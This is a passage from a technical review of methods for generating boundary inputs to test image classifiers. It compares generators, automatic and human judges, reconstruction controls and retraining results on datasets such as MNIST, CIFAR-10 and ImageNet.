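Ambiguous images are hard to find in ordinary datasets. From the 10,000 MNIST test images, Weiss and colleagues took the 300 on which a classifier was most uncertain and selected only 18 as potentially ambiguous. The others were invalid images or clear digits that were difficult for the classifier. This suggests that a classifier's uncertainty is a poor predictor of human uncertainty.

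They therefore built AmbiGuess, a tool that makes ambiguous images without consulting the classifier under test:

1. It trains an autoencoder on only two classes, such as 3 and 8, so that no third class can lie between them.
2. Training pushes the codes of the two classes into separate clusters, with a nearly empty gap in between.
3. AmbiGuess draws codes from the gap, favouring places where a small step changes the image a lot, and decodes them.
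4. A discriminator trained with the autoencoder estimates how likely each class is. For the test set, AmbiGuess keeps an image only if the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25.

Weiss and colleagues then tested the images on networks of four designs. With networks trained only on ordinary images, the two intended classes were the two most probable ones for just 32 per cent of the ambiguous MNIST images and 14 per cent of the FashionMNIST ones. Most of the ambiguous images were therefore not near the intended boundary of an ordinary classifier. Adding ambiguous images to the training data raised the figures to 95 and 87 per cent. This shows that networks can learn AmbiGuess's labels, but it does not show that people would agree with those labels.

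There is little evidence about how people see these images. Weiss and colleagues reviewed 300 random images per dataset themselves and found few bad ones on MNIST, such as an obvious 0 containing a barely visible line that the discriminator had taken for a 1. On FashionMNIST, most examples looked like two items laid on top of each other, because few pairs of garments can be realistically ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues call for a proper experiment with human raters. A study like Kang and colleagues' would be suitable, and including boundary inputs in it would show whether those inputs confuse people as much as images made to be confusing.

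### Automatic judges

Human ratings are not very expensive. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), 364 people judged misclassified images from three kinds of generator. For *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026), crowd workers made 2,976 assessments for about €124, or roughly 4 cents each. At that price, two judgements on each of 10,000 images would cost a little over €800. But people cannot judge every candidate while a search is running, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes.

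Riccio and Tonella tested two older validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on the classifier's own training data and reject images that it reconstructs badly. On average, they agreed with people on validity 78 per cent of the time, but they rejected none of the 26 images from SINVAD and Feature Perturbations that both workers judged invalid. This is probably because the generators were trained on the same kind of data as the validators, so even their invalid images were made of features that resembled that data. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image from every tool. Neither can detect whether a valid image still shows its original class.

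Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) reached an average accuracy of 97 per cent in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* by combining several measures of the difference between two images. Their method is only partly automatic because people must label some images.

A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, can identify the digit or animal in an image, as human raters do. On ordinary generated images, such models often agree with people. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), a model and human annotators agreed on 98 per cent of judgements about whether an image showed the intended subject. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports 95.3 per cent agreement on 365 pass-or-fail questions. But for 117 questions that required supporting evidence, agreement was 68.4 per cent when the model answered directly and 91.5 per cent when the procedure tied its answers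 to evidence.

Agreement with expert annotators also varies by model. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four models with expert annotators on 2,400 generated images and found Cohen's kappa values from 0.47 to 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

None of these experiments used boundary inputs, and there are reasons to expect worse results on them. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and models compared pairs of images to decide which gave stronger evidence of a particular value. Most people rated the two images about the same in 30 of the 60 pairs, but most of the models did so in only 5 pairs. The best model's kappa with the human majority was 0.30. A model judge with the same tendency would probably label an image that mixes the digits 5 and 6 as one or the other, and so report a fault where people see no clear class.

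Irrelevant details can also change a model's answer. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested 13 models on labelling sentences, where they were supposed to ignore any accompanying picture. Adding a picture changed about 20 per cent of the labels, whether or not the picture matched the sentence. The task was different, but the result suggests that testers should keep the prompt and the way they present the images fixed.

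Polling several models does not reliably show what people would see. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, models agreed with one another in 74 per cent of pairwise comparisons and people agreed with one another in 54 per cent, but the models' majority matched the human majority poorly. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that agreement between models does not establish that their judgements are valid. Before using a model as a judge, testers would need people to label a sample of boundary inputs, with "both" and "neither" among the possible answers. They would also need to measure agreement separately for clear and unclear images.

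## Separating the classifier's boundary from the generator's errors

People can tell a tester what a boundary input shows, but not whether the classifier or the generator caused the change of class. If G is the generator, C the classifier and *w* a latent code, a search through latent codes examines

C(G(w))

so the boundary it finds belongs to the two networks together. It can reach the classifier's own boundary only where that boundary crosses the images the generator can make, and only along the paths the search takes. For example, one search with the 2025 version of Mimicry explores at most eight dimensions of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

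### How a generator misleads the test

The simplest problem is an artefact that changes the classifier's prediction. Abdellatif and colleagues note that an image in the middle of a path between two latent codes may have features that neither end has. Suppose a stray stroke appears as a 5 is interpolated towards a 6, and changes the classifier's prediction. If people still read a 5, the classifier has made an error, but ordinary handwriting may never trigger it. The error also does not show how the classifier separates 5s from 6s.

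Generators also replace unusual images with common ones. When Kang and colleagues passed an oddly drawn 7 through autoencoders with very short codes, it came out as a 3, a 9 or a 4, depending on the network. A classifier that answers "3" when shown the rebuilt 3 is correct, but its answer would be marked wrong against the original label. The classifier is also never tested on the odd 7 itself. Longer codes mostly solve this problem on MNIST. With ten or more numbers in the code, the classifier's accuracy on rebuilt digits varied by no more than 10 per cent.

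A longer code does not help if the generator and the classifier learned from the same incomplete data. Suppose the training set contains no crossed 7s. The classifier may then misread a crossed 7, but the generator is unlikely to draw one, so the search misses the fault. Kang and colleagues give the example of a face dataset with few people from some ethnic group. An autoencoder trained on it will rarely produce faces from that group, so SINVAD is a poor tool for finding unfair treatment of them.

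Finally, the generator may turn a gradual change in the latent code into an abrupt change in the picture. If the picture jumps from a 5 to a 6 between two neighbouring codes, the classifier's probabilities will jump too, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the classifier has a steep boundary. Measuring the difference between successive pictures helps separate the two causes. If neighbouring pictures usually differ by 0.2 but differ by 3 where the classifier's answer changes, the generator probably caused the jump. If the difference stays near 0.2 throughout, the steepness comes from the classifier.

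### The reconstruction test

A tester can measure part of the generator's effect by encoding real images, decoding them without changing their codes, and classifying the results. Kang and colleagues did this with a ten-class classifier on ImageNet-32. Its accuracy was 67.4 per cent on the original images, 59.5 per cent on images reconstructed by a very deep variational autoencoder (the kind SINVAD uses for this dataset), and 32.6 per cent on images reconstructed by a simpler, linear one.

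The first autoencoder therefore made the classifier lose at least 12 per cent of its correct answers, and the second at least 52 per cent, before any search began. These are minimums because the classifier may also have gained correct answers on images it originally got wrong, and each gain would hide one loss.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, provide what amounts to a second reconstruction test. They compared variational autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models in the same search procedure. For the autoencoders, each search started from an encoded test image, and they recorded how many of 100 decoded seeds the classifier still labelled correctly:

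| Task | Classifier's reported accuracy | Correct after reconstruction, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99 |
| SVHN | 95.2% | 66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.4% | 39 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 75.0% over all classes | 14 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 75.0% over all classes | 25 |

The autoencoder barely lowers the classifier's accuracy on MNIST, but it cuts accuracy by more than half on CIFAR-10. Results on digits are therefore weak evidence of how reliable the same method is on photographs.

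The few ImageNet seeds that remained were also easy to push over the boundary. With the larger of two mutation sizes, teddy bear images from the autoencoder changed class after 1.4 iterations on average, compared with 26 for those from a GAN. Maryam and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's smoother latent space. Another possible reason is that the blurred reconstructions had already lost much of what the classifier relies on, so almost any further change was enough to alter the predicted class.

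### Counting only the changes that the search causes

These results suggest a simple control:

1. Reconstruct each seed without changing its code, and keep it only if the classifier is right both before and after.
2. Start the search from this code and compare each new image with the reconstruction instead of the original.
3. Report the changed answers as a share of the seeds kept, along with the number set aside.

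Suppose a tester has 100 correctly classified photographs, and reconstruction alone changes the classifier's answer for 12 of them. If the search changes the answer for 44 of the other 88, the search's success rate is 50 per cent. Without the control, the tester would report 56 changes out of 100, including the 12 caused by reconstruction.

SINVAD particularly needs this control because it minimises the distance from the seed's code. If the classifier already assigns the reconstruction a new class, the unchanged code has the minimum distance, zero. The search would then move towards the autoencoder's own error, which would look like a very small change that crosses the boundary.

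Mimicry already satisfies the first step by screening its seeds, but the mixing also needs a control. A tester could mix the codes of two 5s, using the same layers and weights as for a 5 and a 6. If the classifier often changes its answer for these mixtures too, much of the effect comes from mixing codes rather than from moving toward another class.

Neither control makes up for images that the generator cannot produce, but the seeds set aside show which real images the search cannot start from. Testers should examine these directly, because a classifier may well perform poorly on the same unusual images as the generator.

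### How close the boundary is to ordinary photographs

Given these problems, a tester might prefer to search through pixels without a generator, but a pixel search has the drawback that it almost always succeeds. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how close the boundary is to 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they looked for the shortest change to the pixels that would alter the classifier's answer. They then repeated the search, requiring each new change to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions.

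They tested two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training images to make a classifier harder to fool. The published accuracies, divided by each classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, give the number of images out of 100 whose class changed:

| Length of change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
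|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, would alter each value by only about one of the 255 brightness steps. Yet for the classifier with ordinary training, a change of this length was enough to change the predicted class of 98 images in the first direction and 89 in the tenth. Even in the fiftieth direction, the changes were hard to see.

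To test whether the boundary is also close between these directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of the directions for each image and located the boundary along each one by bisection. The distance grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions, so the boundary is close between the directions as well as along them. However, they left out combinations that reached the boundary only at impossible pixel values, such as a brightness below zero, which removed up to 60 per cent of the combinations for classifiers with ordinary training.

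The "large subspaces" in the paper's conclusion cover fifty of the 3,072 available directions, less than 2 per cent, and the search chose those fifty because the boundary was close. On MNIST, the boundary is close in far fewer directions. A change of length 2 reduced one classifier's accuracy from 98.6 to 1.8 per cent in the first direction, but only to 93.6 per cent in the tenth.

For photographs, at least, this result makes a boundary's closeness in pixel space much less useful as a test result. If nearly every image has a boundary this close, finding one does not identify a particular weakness. The distance also does not show how well the classifier handles ordinary pictures. The ResNet-50 with ordinary training classified 95.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 90.8 per cent for the adversarially trained one, but the more accurate model's boundary was much closer.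 Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the distance far more than architecture or accuracy did.

This is the main argument for restricting the search to realistic images, where a short distance to the boundary is less common and so more informative. But if a change of one brightness step per pixel can alter the classifier's answer, a generator's errors are easily large enough to do so. Most do not, because they rarely point in a sensitive direction. However, a search may try thousands of images and keep those that change the answer, which favours the errors that do point in such a direction. The reconstruction test examines one unselected image per seed, so it probably underestimates the share of changes caused by the generator.

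Repeating the search with a generator of a different design would help determine whether a confusion comes from the classifier or the generator. Two generators are unlikely to make the same small errors, so a confusion that appears with both probably comes from the classifier, unless both generators learned from data with the same gaps.

### Adversarial examples on the image manifold

Researchers discussed the restriction to realistic images before boundary testers adopted it. They often picture realistic images as a thin, curved surface in the space of all pixel arrays, called the image manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) asked whether adversarial examples lie off this surface.

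The surface is normally unknown, so they built a dataset for which they knew it exactly. A program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and moved, slanted, scaled and rotated them at random. For any altered image, they could then search for the closest picture the program could draw. With ordinary adversarial examples, the closest picture was almost always the original letter, so the alteration had moved the image almost straight off the surface. The 50 directions of Paiton and colleagues suggest how many ways a small change can move a photograph off the surface.

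Stutz and colleagues then searched on the surface itself by changing the slant, size or rotation of a letter while keeping its font and class fixed, and still found images that the classifier got wrong. Because the program draws every letter exactly, these errors cannot come from a badly trained generator, so they are good evidence that classifiers have real faults on realistic images. The labels are a little less certain than the images, since an H turned by 90 degrees looks like a capital I with serifs.

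For real datasets, they had to learn the surface, so they trained a separate generator for each class. A generator that has seen only 8s should keep producing 8s, so this design protects the label better than mixing the codes of two classes. Each generator combined a variational autoencoder with a GAN and used codes of only ten numbers, each of which the search could change by at most 0.3. The search found errors after removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Such examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial ones.

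The learned generators again introduced errors of their own. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the generated images, such as an irregular letter A, lie off the true surface, and that the generator's quality limited the results on celebrity portraits.

They conclude that adversarial examples on the surface are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake a classifier makes on new test images. This follows partly from their definition, which requires the original class to remain the most probable under the true distribution of images. More usefully, adding such examples to the training set improved accuracy on ordinary test images.

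Later work looked more closely at the causes of these errors. *NatADiff* (2025) starts from the view that natural errors arise when a classifier relies on context instead of the object. For instance, a classifier that associates water with ducks might misclassify a hen beside a pond. *NatADiff* steers a diffusion model towards places where two classes meet. The images contain more context from the rival class as they approach the boundary, which makes them useful for finding such shortcuts. However, an image could also come to show both objects, in which case neither label is clearly wrong.

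### Whether diffusion models remove the errors

Diffusion models usually generate better photographic images than older generators do. The diffusion model in the comparison by Maryam and colleagues was Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model already trained on other images before they adapted it to each dataset, so it does not necessarily share all the gaps in the classifier's training data. The table shows how many misclassified images human raters judged to be faults, all at the larger mutation size.

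| Task | Variational autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Diffusion produced the most faults on all three photographic tasks and the fewest on both kinds of digit. The paper's text states that diffusion produced up to 32 times as many faults as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 and 5, a ratio of about seven. Even on CIFAR-10, more than half of diffusion's misclassified images were not faults. Diffusion also took between one and two seconds per image, while the other generators took at most 21 milliseconds.

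HyNeA, the diffusion-based tool from two of Mimicry's developers and their colleagues, preserves the original class more often than Mimicry. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, raters still saw the original ImageNet class in 79 per cent of HyNeA's images and 29 per cent of Mimicry's. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the realism of HyNeA's images at 0.75 on average and Mimicry's at 0.39. The differences are large, but the study had only 20 raters and 20 images per tool. The tools also used different generators, as in the earlier comparisons.

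HyNeA attaches a second network to the diffusion model. At first this network has no effect, so the starting image is what the diffusion model produces on its own, and HyNeA checks that the classifier classifies it correctly. HyNeA then trains the second network separately for each image until the classifier's prediction changes.

SINVAD and Mimicry leave the generator unchanged and choose among the images it can already make. HyNeA changes how the generator produces images, which weakens the protection a generator is supposed to provide, because HyNeA could in principle learn to add exactly the artefacts that mislead the classifier. A penalty on pixel differences limits the size of the changes, but the measurements of Paiton and colleagues show that very small changes can be enough to mislead it. The high ratings show that the images look right, but the images could still contain artefacts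 too faint for people to notice.

A diffusion model can change the classifier's answer even without a search. Some defences against adversarial examples use such a model to remove noise from every image before classification. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) warns that this can cause errors on unfamiliar images that the classifier would otherwise get right. One reason is that developers often train classifiers on rotated and recoloured pictures but leave these out when they train diffusion models, which are meant to produce natural images. The classifier can therefore handle some images that the diffusion model cannot reproduce faithfully. Testers should run the reconstruction test on diffusion models too.

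Other tools cross the classifier's boundary before they generate a picture. *BOOD* (2025) generates unusual images for training systems that detect unfamiliar inputs. It changes an image's features, the numbers that a network extracts from the picture, until the classifier's prediction switches, and then has Stable Diffusion draw the result. The finished image may therefore lie on either side of the boundary or well away from it, so for boundary testing the classifier would have to check it.

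The label problem disappears if the classifier's task is to detect AI-generated images. Every image the generator makes is then correctly labelled "generated", however odd it looks, and the classifier can legitimately use artefacts as clues. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) uses a generator to explore the boundary of such a detector and adds the resulting images to the detector's training data. One round raised a ResNet-50 detector's average balanced accuracy by 14.6 per cent, and two more rounds added 1.3 and 0.7 per cent. The paper attributes the gain to images that the generator can make but that ordinary sampling rarely produces.

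## What boundary inputs show that a search for misclassifications does not

A boundary input takes more work to produce than a misclassified image. The tester has to find where the predicted class changes, check that the generator did not cause the change, and ask people what the image shows. To search for misclassifications, the tester needs only reliably labeled images and keeps the ones the classifier gets wrong.

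For a digit classifier, a search for misclassifications might return 40 images, each with its correct digit and the digit the classifier gave. A boundary search returns a location, such as t = 0.37 on the path from a particular 5 to a particular 6, along with the direction in which the image was changing and the two classes that meet there. Weißl and colleagues point out that the classifier may be right or wrong about an image at the boundary, and they distinguish Mimicry from tools that focus only on misclassification. Some tools, such as SINVAD, do some of each kind of search.

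### Whether the class changes in the right place

Every classifier that gives more than one answer has a decision boundary, even a perfect one. A standard neural network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels. If a picture gradually changes from an image the network labels 5 into one it labels 6, the probability of "5" starts as the highest and ends below that of "6", so somewhere on the way it must tie with another class for the highest. A hundred images with margins below 0.01 therefore show that the search works, but do not prove a defect in the classifier.

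To judge the classifier, a tester has to compare its boundary with the point at which people change their answer. Suppose people judge images along one path from a 5 to a 6, and two classifiers label the same images:

| Position on the path | People who see a 6 | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 1% | 6 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 4% | 6 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 50% | 6 | 6 |
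| 0.70 | 98% | 6 | 6 |

Bisection puts A's boundary at 0.37 and B's at 0.58. A search for misclassifications could find the image at 0.40 and so show that A has a fault. Locating the boundary also shows that the fault extends from 0.37 to at least 0.50. For B, a search for misclassifications would find nothing on this path, but that could also happen if the search was not thorough enough. The boundary search gives positive evidence for B, because B's label changes at about the same point as people's labels do.

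In the human studies of DeepJanus and Mimicry, people judged single images or pairs, not a series of images along one path. These studies can show that a classifier's boundary passes through legible digits, but not how far it lies from where people would put the boundary. Measuring that distance would take care, since a step of 0.1 along the path may change one image far more than another.

### Which classes the classifier confuses

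Testers usually find which classes a classifier confuses by counting its errors on labelled test images, but an accurate classifier makes hardly any errors on many pairs of classes. Kang and colleagues instead measure how often SINVAD's targeted search succeeds in turning an image of one chosen class into an image that the classifier assigns to another. They made 1,000 attempts for each pair of MNIST digits, and the success rates differed more clearly between pairs than the test errors did.

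To see whether SINVAD's success rate reveals a real problem, they planted one by mislabelling training data. On MNIST they mixed the labels of digits that the classifier rarely confuses: 0 with 1, 2 with 5, and 6 with 7. On ImageNet-32 they mixed spiders with Siamese cats, jellyfish with mazes, and airliners with dogs. They trained a network at each level of mislabelling and measured how closely the success rate and the ordinary test error followed that level. The table gives the average correlations, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

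| Dataset | Polluted labels | SINVAD's success rate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Up to 10% | 0.877 | 0.525 |
| MNIST | 20% or more | 0.977 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet-32 | Up to 10% | 0.829 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet-32 | 20% or more | 0.911 | 0.930 |

SINVAD's advantage is large at low levels of pollution and disappears at high ones. A plausible reason is that light pollution can shift the decision boundary without causing many test errors. If 10 per cent of the 0s are labelled "1", then "0" is still the best answer for an ordinary 0, and a network that learns this will make few extra errors on test images. But it has also learned that such an image is sometimes labelled "1", so it may give "1" a probability nearer to 0.1 than to zero. This would bring the boundary closer to ordinary 0s and make SINVAD's task easier. MNIST also has only about 1,000 test images per digit, so a handful of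 errors can change the test error by chance.

The experiment is good evidence that the region around the boundary can reveal a training problem before test errors do. It does not show that a boundary search beats a search for misclassifications, because Kang and colleagues compared SINVAD only with errors on a fixed test set. A search that tried to make the classifier label a 0 as "1", without staying close to the seed, might have had a similar success rate. The experiment also left out a simpler alternative. If pollution raises the probability of "1" for ordinary 0s, a tester could detect it by averaging that probability over the test images, without generating new ones.

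Using the method on a real classifier would be harder. Kang and colleagues compared each success rate with that of a network trained on clean labels, but a tester who suspects bad labels has no such network. They also chose pairs that look different, so a high success rate was suspicious. For 4 and 9, a high rate might only reflect how similarly people write them. The rate is therefore most useful for deciding which pairs to inspect first.

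### What a close pair shows about the cause

Whatever differs between two nearly identical images with different answers must have changed the classifier's answer, but in the closest pairs that difference is hard to see. *Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) studied pairs of similar classes, such as pugs and Chihuahuas, and found the images at the boundary "visually indistinguishable" even though the classifier's probabilities changed abruptly.

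Their method links a classifier to the image generator StyleGAN-XL. They generate 5,000 images per class, record the activity in the classifier's last layer before its output, and fit a linear function that converts this activity into the generator's code *w*. They then shift the activity for a pug until the classifier classifies it as a Chihuahua, and use the generator to produce the images along the way. A second network outlines parts of the dog, such as the ears and legs. They can then measure five properties, including area and brightness, for each of nine parts.

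From pug to Chihuahua, the ears grew steadily across the boundary, while brightness stopped increasing soon after it. From Border collie to Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became brighter around the boundary. These measurements come from the whole path, so a tester who kept only the final pair would lose them.

Even the whole path does not establish which feature the classifier uses. Chihuahuas have large ears, so almost any route towards a Chihuahua will enlarge them, whether or not the classifier pays attention to ears. For a small step, the change in the classifier's score is approximately

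change in score = sum over all features of (weight of the feature × change in the feature)

The two images in a boundary pair show what changed, but not how much each change affected the classification. If ears grow by 2 per cent and fur brightens by 2 per cent between the two images, a classifier that relies only on ears could change its label, and so could one that relies only on brightness.

One solution is to collect many pairs around the same image. *ABLE* (2025) makes each pair with two adversarial attacks, the first to change the image's class and the second to change the result back to the original class. It uses these pairs to build a simple local model of the classifier. The number of pairs needed depends on how many ways the image can vary. Mimicry's smaller generators have eight layer weights, so eight boundary points in general position determine a flat approximation to the boundary,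 and its tilt shows how much each layer matters. The same approximation in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would need 3,072 points.

The other solution is to change one feature at a time, as the tool Detect does in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*. Detect changes the individual scales that StyleGAN applies to its feature maps. The face generator has 9,088 of these scales. Detect uses the classifier's gradients to select the most promising ones, changes each separately, and records those that lower the classifier's score by at least 40 per cent. A vision-language model then compares the images before and after each change and classifies the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. For an eyeglasses classifier, adding or removing glasses is relevant, but raising the eyebrows is not.

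Detect found that a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer responded to different cues, although they detected eyeglasses with similar accuracy (99.7 and 99.2 per cent). Of the frequently recurring changes that strongly affected the ResNet, 79 per cent (329 of 415) were relevant to glasses, compared with 33 per cent (55 of 168) for the transformer. The irrelevant cues included eyebrow height and clothing for the ResNet, and face width and lighting for the transformer. A list of the few test images that each network got wrong would probably not have revealed this difference.

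The separation is imperfect because changing one scale can still affect several features. The vision-language model can also misjudge what changed, and it agreed with people less on this task than on naming an image's class. More importantly for boundary testing, a 40 per cent fall in the score can leave the classifier's answer unchanged. The result supports controlled changes to single features, which a tester could apply just as well to an image far from the boundary.

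Detect also has a second stage that adjusts a feature until the image is close to the boundary. The paper compares a simplified version, which skips the judgement of relevance, with Mimicry on 50 seeds per task. A similarity score of 1 means the image is identical to the seed.

| Task | Boundary distance: Detect | Boundary distance: Mimicry | Similarity to seed: Detect | Similarity to seed: Mimicry |
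|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 0.060 | 2.996 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Gender | 0.566 | 1.867 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Cars | 0.644 | 0.259 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Dog breeds | 0.457 | 0.422 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

Detect's images stayed much closer to their seeds on every task, so comparing them with the seeds is more informative. Mimicry's dog has a similarity of only 0.16 to its seed and differs in so many ways that the comparison cannot isolate any one feature. Mimicry still got closer to the boundary on cars, and the difference on dog breeds was not significant. Its poor results on faces may have more to do with the generator, which could not produce a face with glasses on request. Detect also had access to the classifier's gradients, which Mimicry does not use.

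### Whether boundary inputs help repair a classifier

In ordinary software, a failed boundary test often helps a programmer find an incorrect comparison operator. A neural network has no such line of code to correct, so the usual repair is to add the test images to the training data and retrain. This works only if the new images have the right labels. On MNIST, people judged Mimicry's images to show the seed's class 46 per cent of the time, so a developer who gave every image its seed's label would contradict people about half the time.

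A limited search of the literature turned up only three relevant retraining experiments, none of which compares boundary inputs with other misclassified images. The clearest gain in ordinary accuracy comes from ARGUS, the tool in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*. Like LATTE, ARGUS moves an image's latent code a fixed fraction of the way towards that of an image from another class. The experiment added 1,000 of the resulting images to each training set and trained the classifier for ten more rounds. As a control, it added 1,000 real images from the test set instead.

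| Images added | MNIST, LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.12% | 85.24% | 75.52% |
| Real images | 98.21% | 85.72% | 75.79% |
| Blends, 10% of the way | 98.43% | 86.29% | 75.93% |
| Blends, 20% of the way | 99.28% | 87.46% | 76.21% |
| Blends, 30% of the way | 99.18% | 88.02% | 76.47% |

On CIFAR-10, extra training on the best blends raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, while extra training on real images raised it by 0.5, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. But ARGUS does not locate the boundary, so some of its blends may lie well short of it and others well beyond it. The blends may also have helped by adding variety. A control with blends that the classifier already got right, or blends of two images from the same class, would have tested this. The CIFAR-10 classifier also had more room to improve than a good modern one,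 which gets well over 95 per cent of these images right.

Detect's images come from a search for the boundary. In the repair experiment, they made up 20 per cent of the new training data for the eyeglasses classifier, and only the network's final layer changed. Accuracy rose from 93.5 to 100 per cent on generated images held back from training, but these were the same kind of image the classifier had just trained on and were labelled by the same vision-language model. Accuracy on real photographs stayed at 99.7 per cent, which left almost no room for improvement, so the experiment could hardly have shown a wider benefit.

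*Where Detectors Fail* reports the most convincing benefit from exploring a boundary, because its detector of AI-generated images also improved on images from generators it had not been trained on. The result may not hold for a digit classifier, which lacks that detector's guarantee of correct labels.

Retraining on test images can also make a classifier less accurate. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) describes earlier results in which retraining with several testing tools lowered a classifier's accuracy, while retraining with one that used a GAN raised it slightly. The paper concludes that inputs from adversarial attacks tend to reduce accuracy. If so, being close to the boundary is not enough to make an image useful for training, and realism and correct labels may matter more.

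### Errors that a boundary search throws away

Mimicry discards any seed that the classifier gets wrong because, as Weißl and colleagues put it, such an image is "already failure-inducing". The first-flip search of Merabishvili and colleagues also skips such seeds. This makes sense for a tool that must start on the correct side of the boundary, but a search for misclassifications would keep these images.

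Suppose a tester generates 1,000 digits, all of them legible and correctly labelled:

| Classifier's answer | Margin | Images | Kept as errors | Used as boundary seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Above 0.2 | 900 | No | Yes |
| Correct | 0.2 or less | 50 | No | Yes |
| Wrong | 0.2 or less | 20 | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Above 0.2 | 30 | Yes | No |

The plain search finds all 50 errors with 1,000 queries. The boundary search makes the same 1,000 queries, discards the 50 errors and starts from the other 950 images. It would then use another 14.25 million queries at Mimicry's full budget of 15,000 per seed. It may well find faults that resemble the 20 narrow errors, since those errors lie near the boundary it explores.

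A boundary search may miss the 30 confident errors. Perhaps they are all 7s with a crossbar, which the classifier takes for 4s. The boundary for these errors lies somewhere between a plain 7 and a crossed one, and a search from a plain 7 towards a 1 would not necessarily cross it. These errors may also be the most harmful in use, because a system that sends images with small margins to a person would catch the 20 narrow errors but not the 30 confident ones.

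The plain search also misses the 50 images that the classifier only just gets right, although a slightly different pen stroke might change its answer for any of them. A tester could find these images without a boundary search by sorting the correctly classified images by margin, but the margin would not show which change of stroke could cause a misclassification.

Saving the discarded seeds would recover the confident errors with almost no extra work, and people would have to check only 50 images to remove any that the generator had drawn badly. A tester could then bisect between a crossed 7 that the classifier gets wrong and a plain 7 that it gets right. Both ends show a 7, so the images in between are likely to show one as well. The point where the predicted label changes would therefore be much easier to interpret than on a path between a 7 and a 1, and it would show how long a crossbar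 has to be before the classifier fails.

### How often such inputs occur in use

Neither a search for boundary inputs nor one that keeps altering an image until the classifier mislabels it measures how often such images will occur in use. Both select images for their effect on the classifier, so a thousand results could represent one photograph in ten or one in a billion.

In the toy example, the first 1,000 digits came from ordinary sampling, so their 5 per cent error rate is an estimate of the classifier's error rate on the generator's images, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 6.5 per cent. But if the generator produces crossed 7s less often than people do, the true error rate in use will be higher.

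Estimating the error rate in use requires a random sample of real images from where the classifier will be used. Images with a small margin, for which the prediction is uncertain, can be counted without labels. If 3 per cent of the incoming images have a margin below 0.1, boundary tests on the classes involved may be worthwhile. That count misses confident errors, so people would still have to label a sample of the other images.

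### An experiment that would decide between the two searches

Merabishvili and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, since they had people confirm each fault and counted the seeds used. Both of their procedures look for changes of class from correctly classified seeds, however, and they did not retrain the classifier. A decisive experiment would give three methods the same classifier, the same generator and the same number of classifier queries:

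- ordinary sampling, which keeps every misclassified image;
- a search that pushes each seed towards a confident wrong answer;
- a search for the boundary between two classes.

The query limit should include the queries spent on screening seeds. A limit of 100,000 queries per method, for example, would allow Mimicry only six full searches of 15,000 queries, but about 5,000 bisections of 20 queries each. The result could therefore depend on which boundary method the experimenters choose, so they should test at least one that uses few queries per search and one that uses many.

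People would then name the class in an equal number of images from each method, without knowing the method, the seed's class or the classifier's answer. Their options would need to include "more than one class" and "none". An image would count as a fault only if most people agreed on a class and the classifier gave a different one. The experimenters should also remove near-duplicates, since a developer learns little more from 500 versions of the same crossed 7 than from one.

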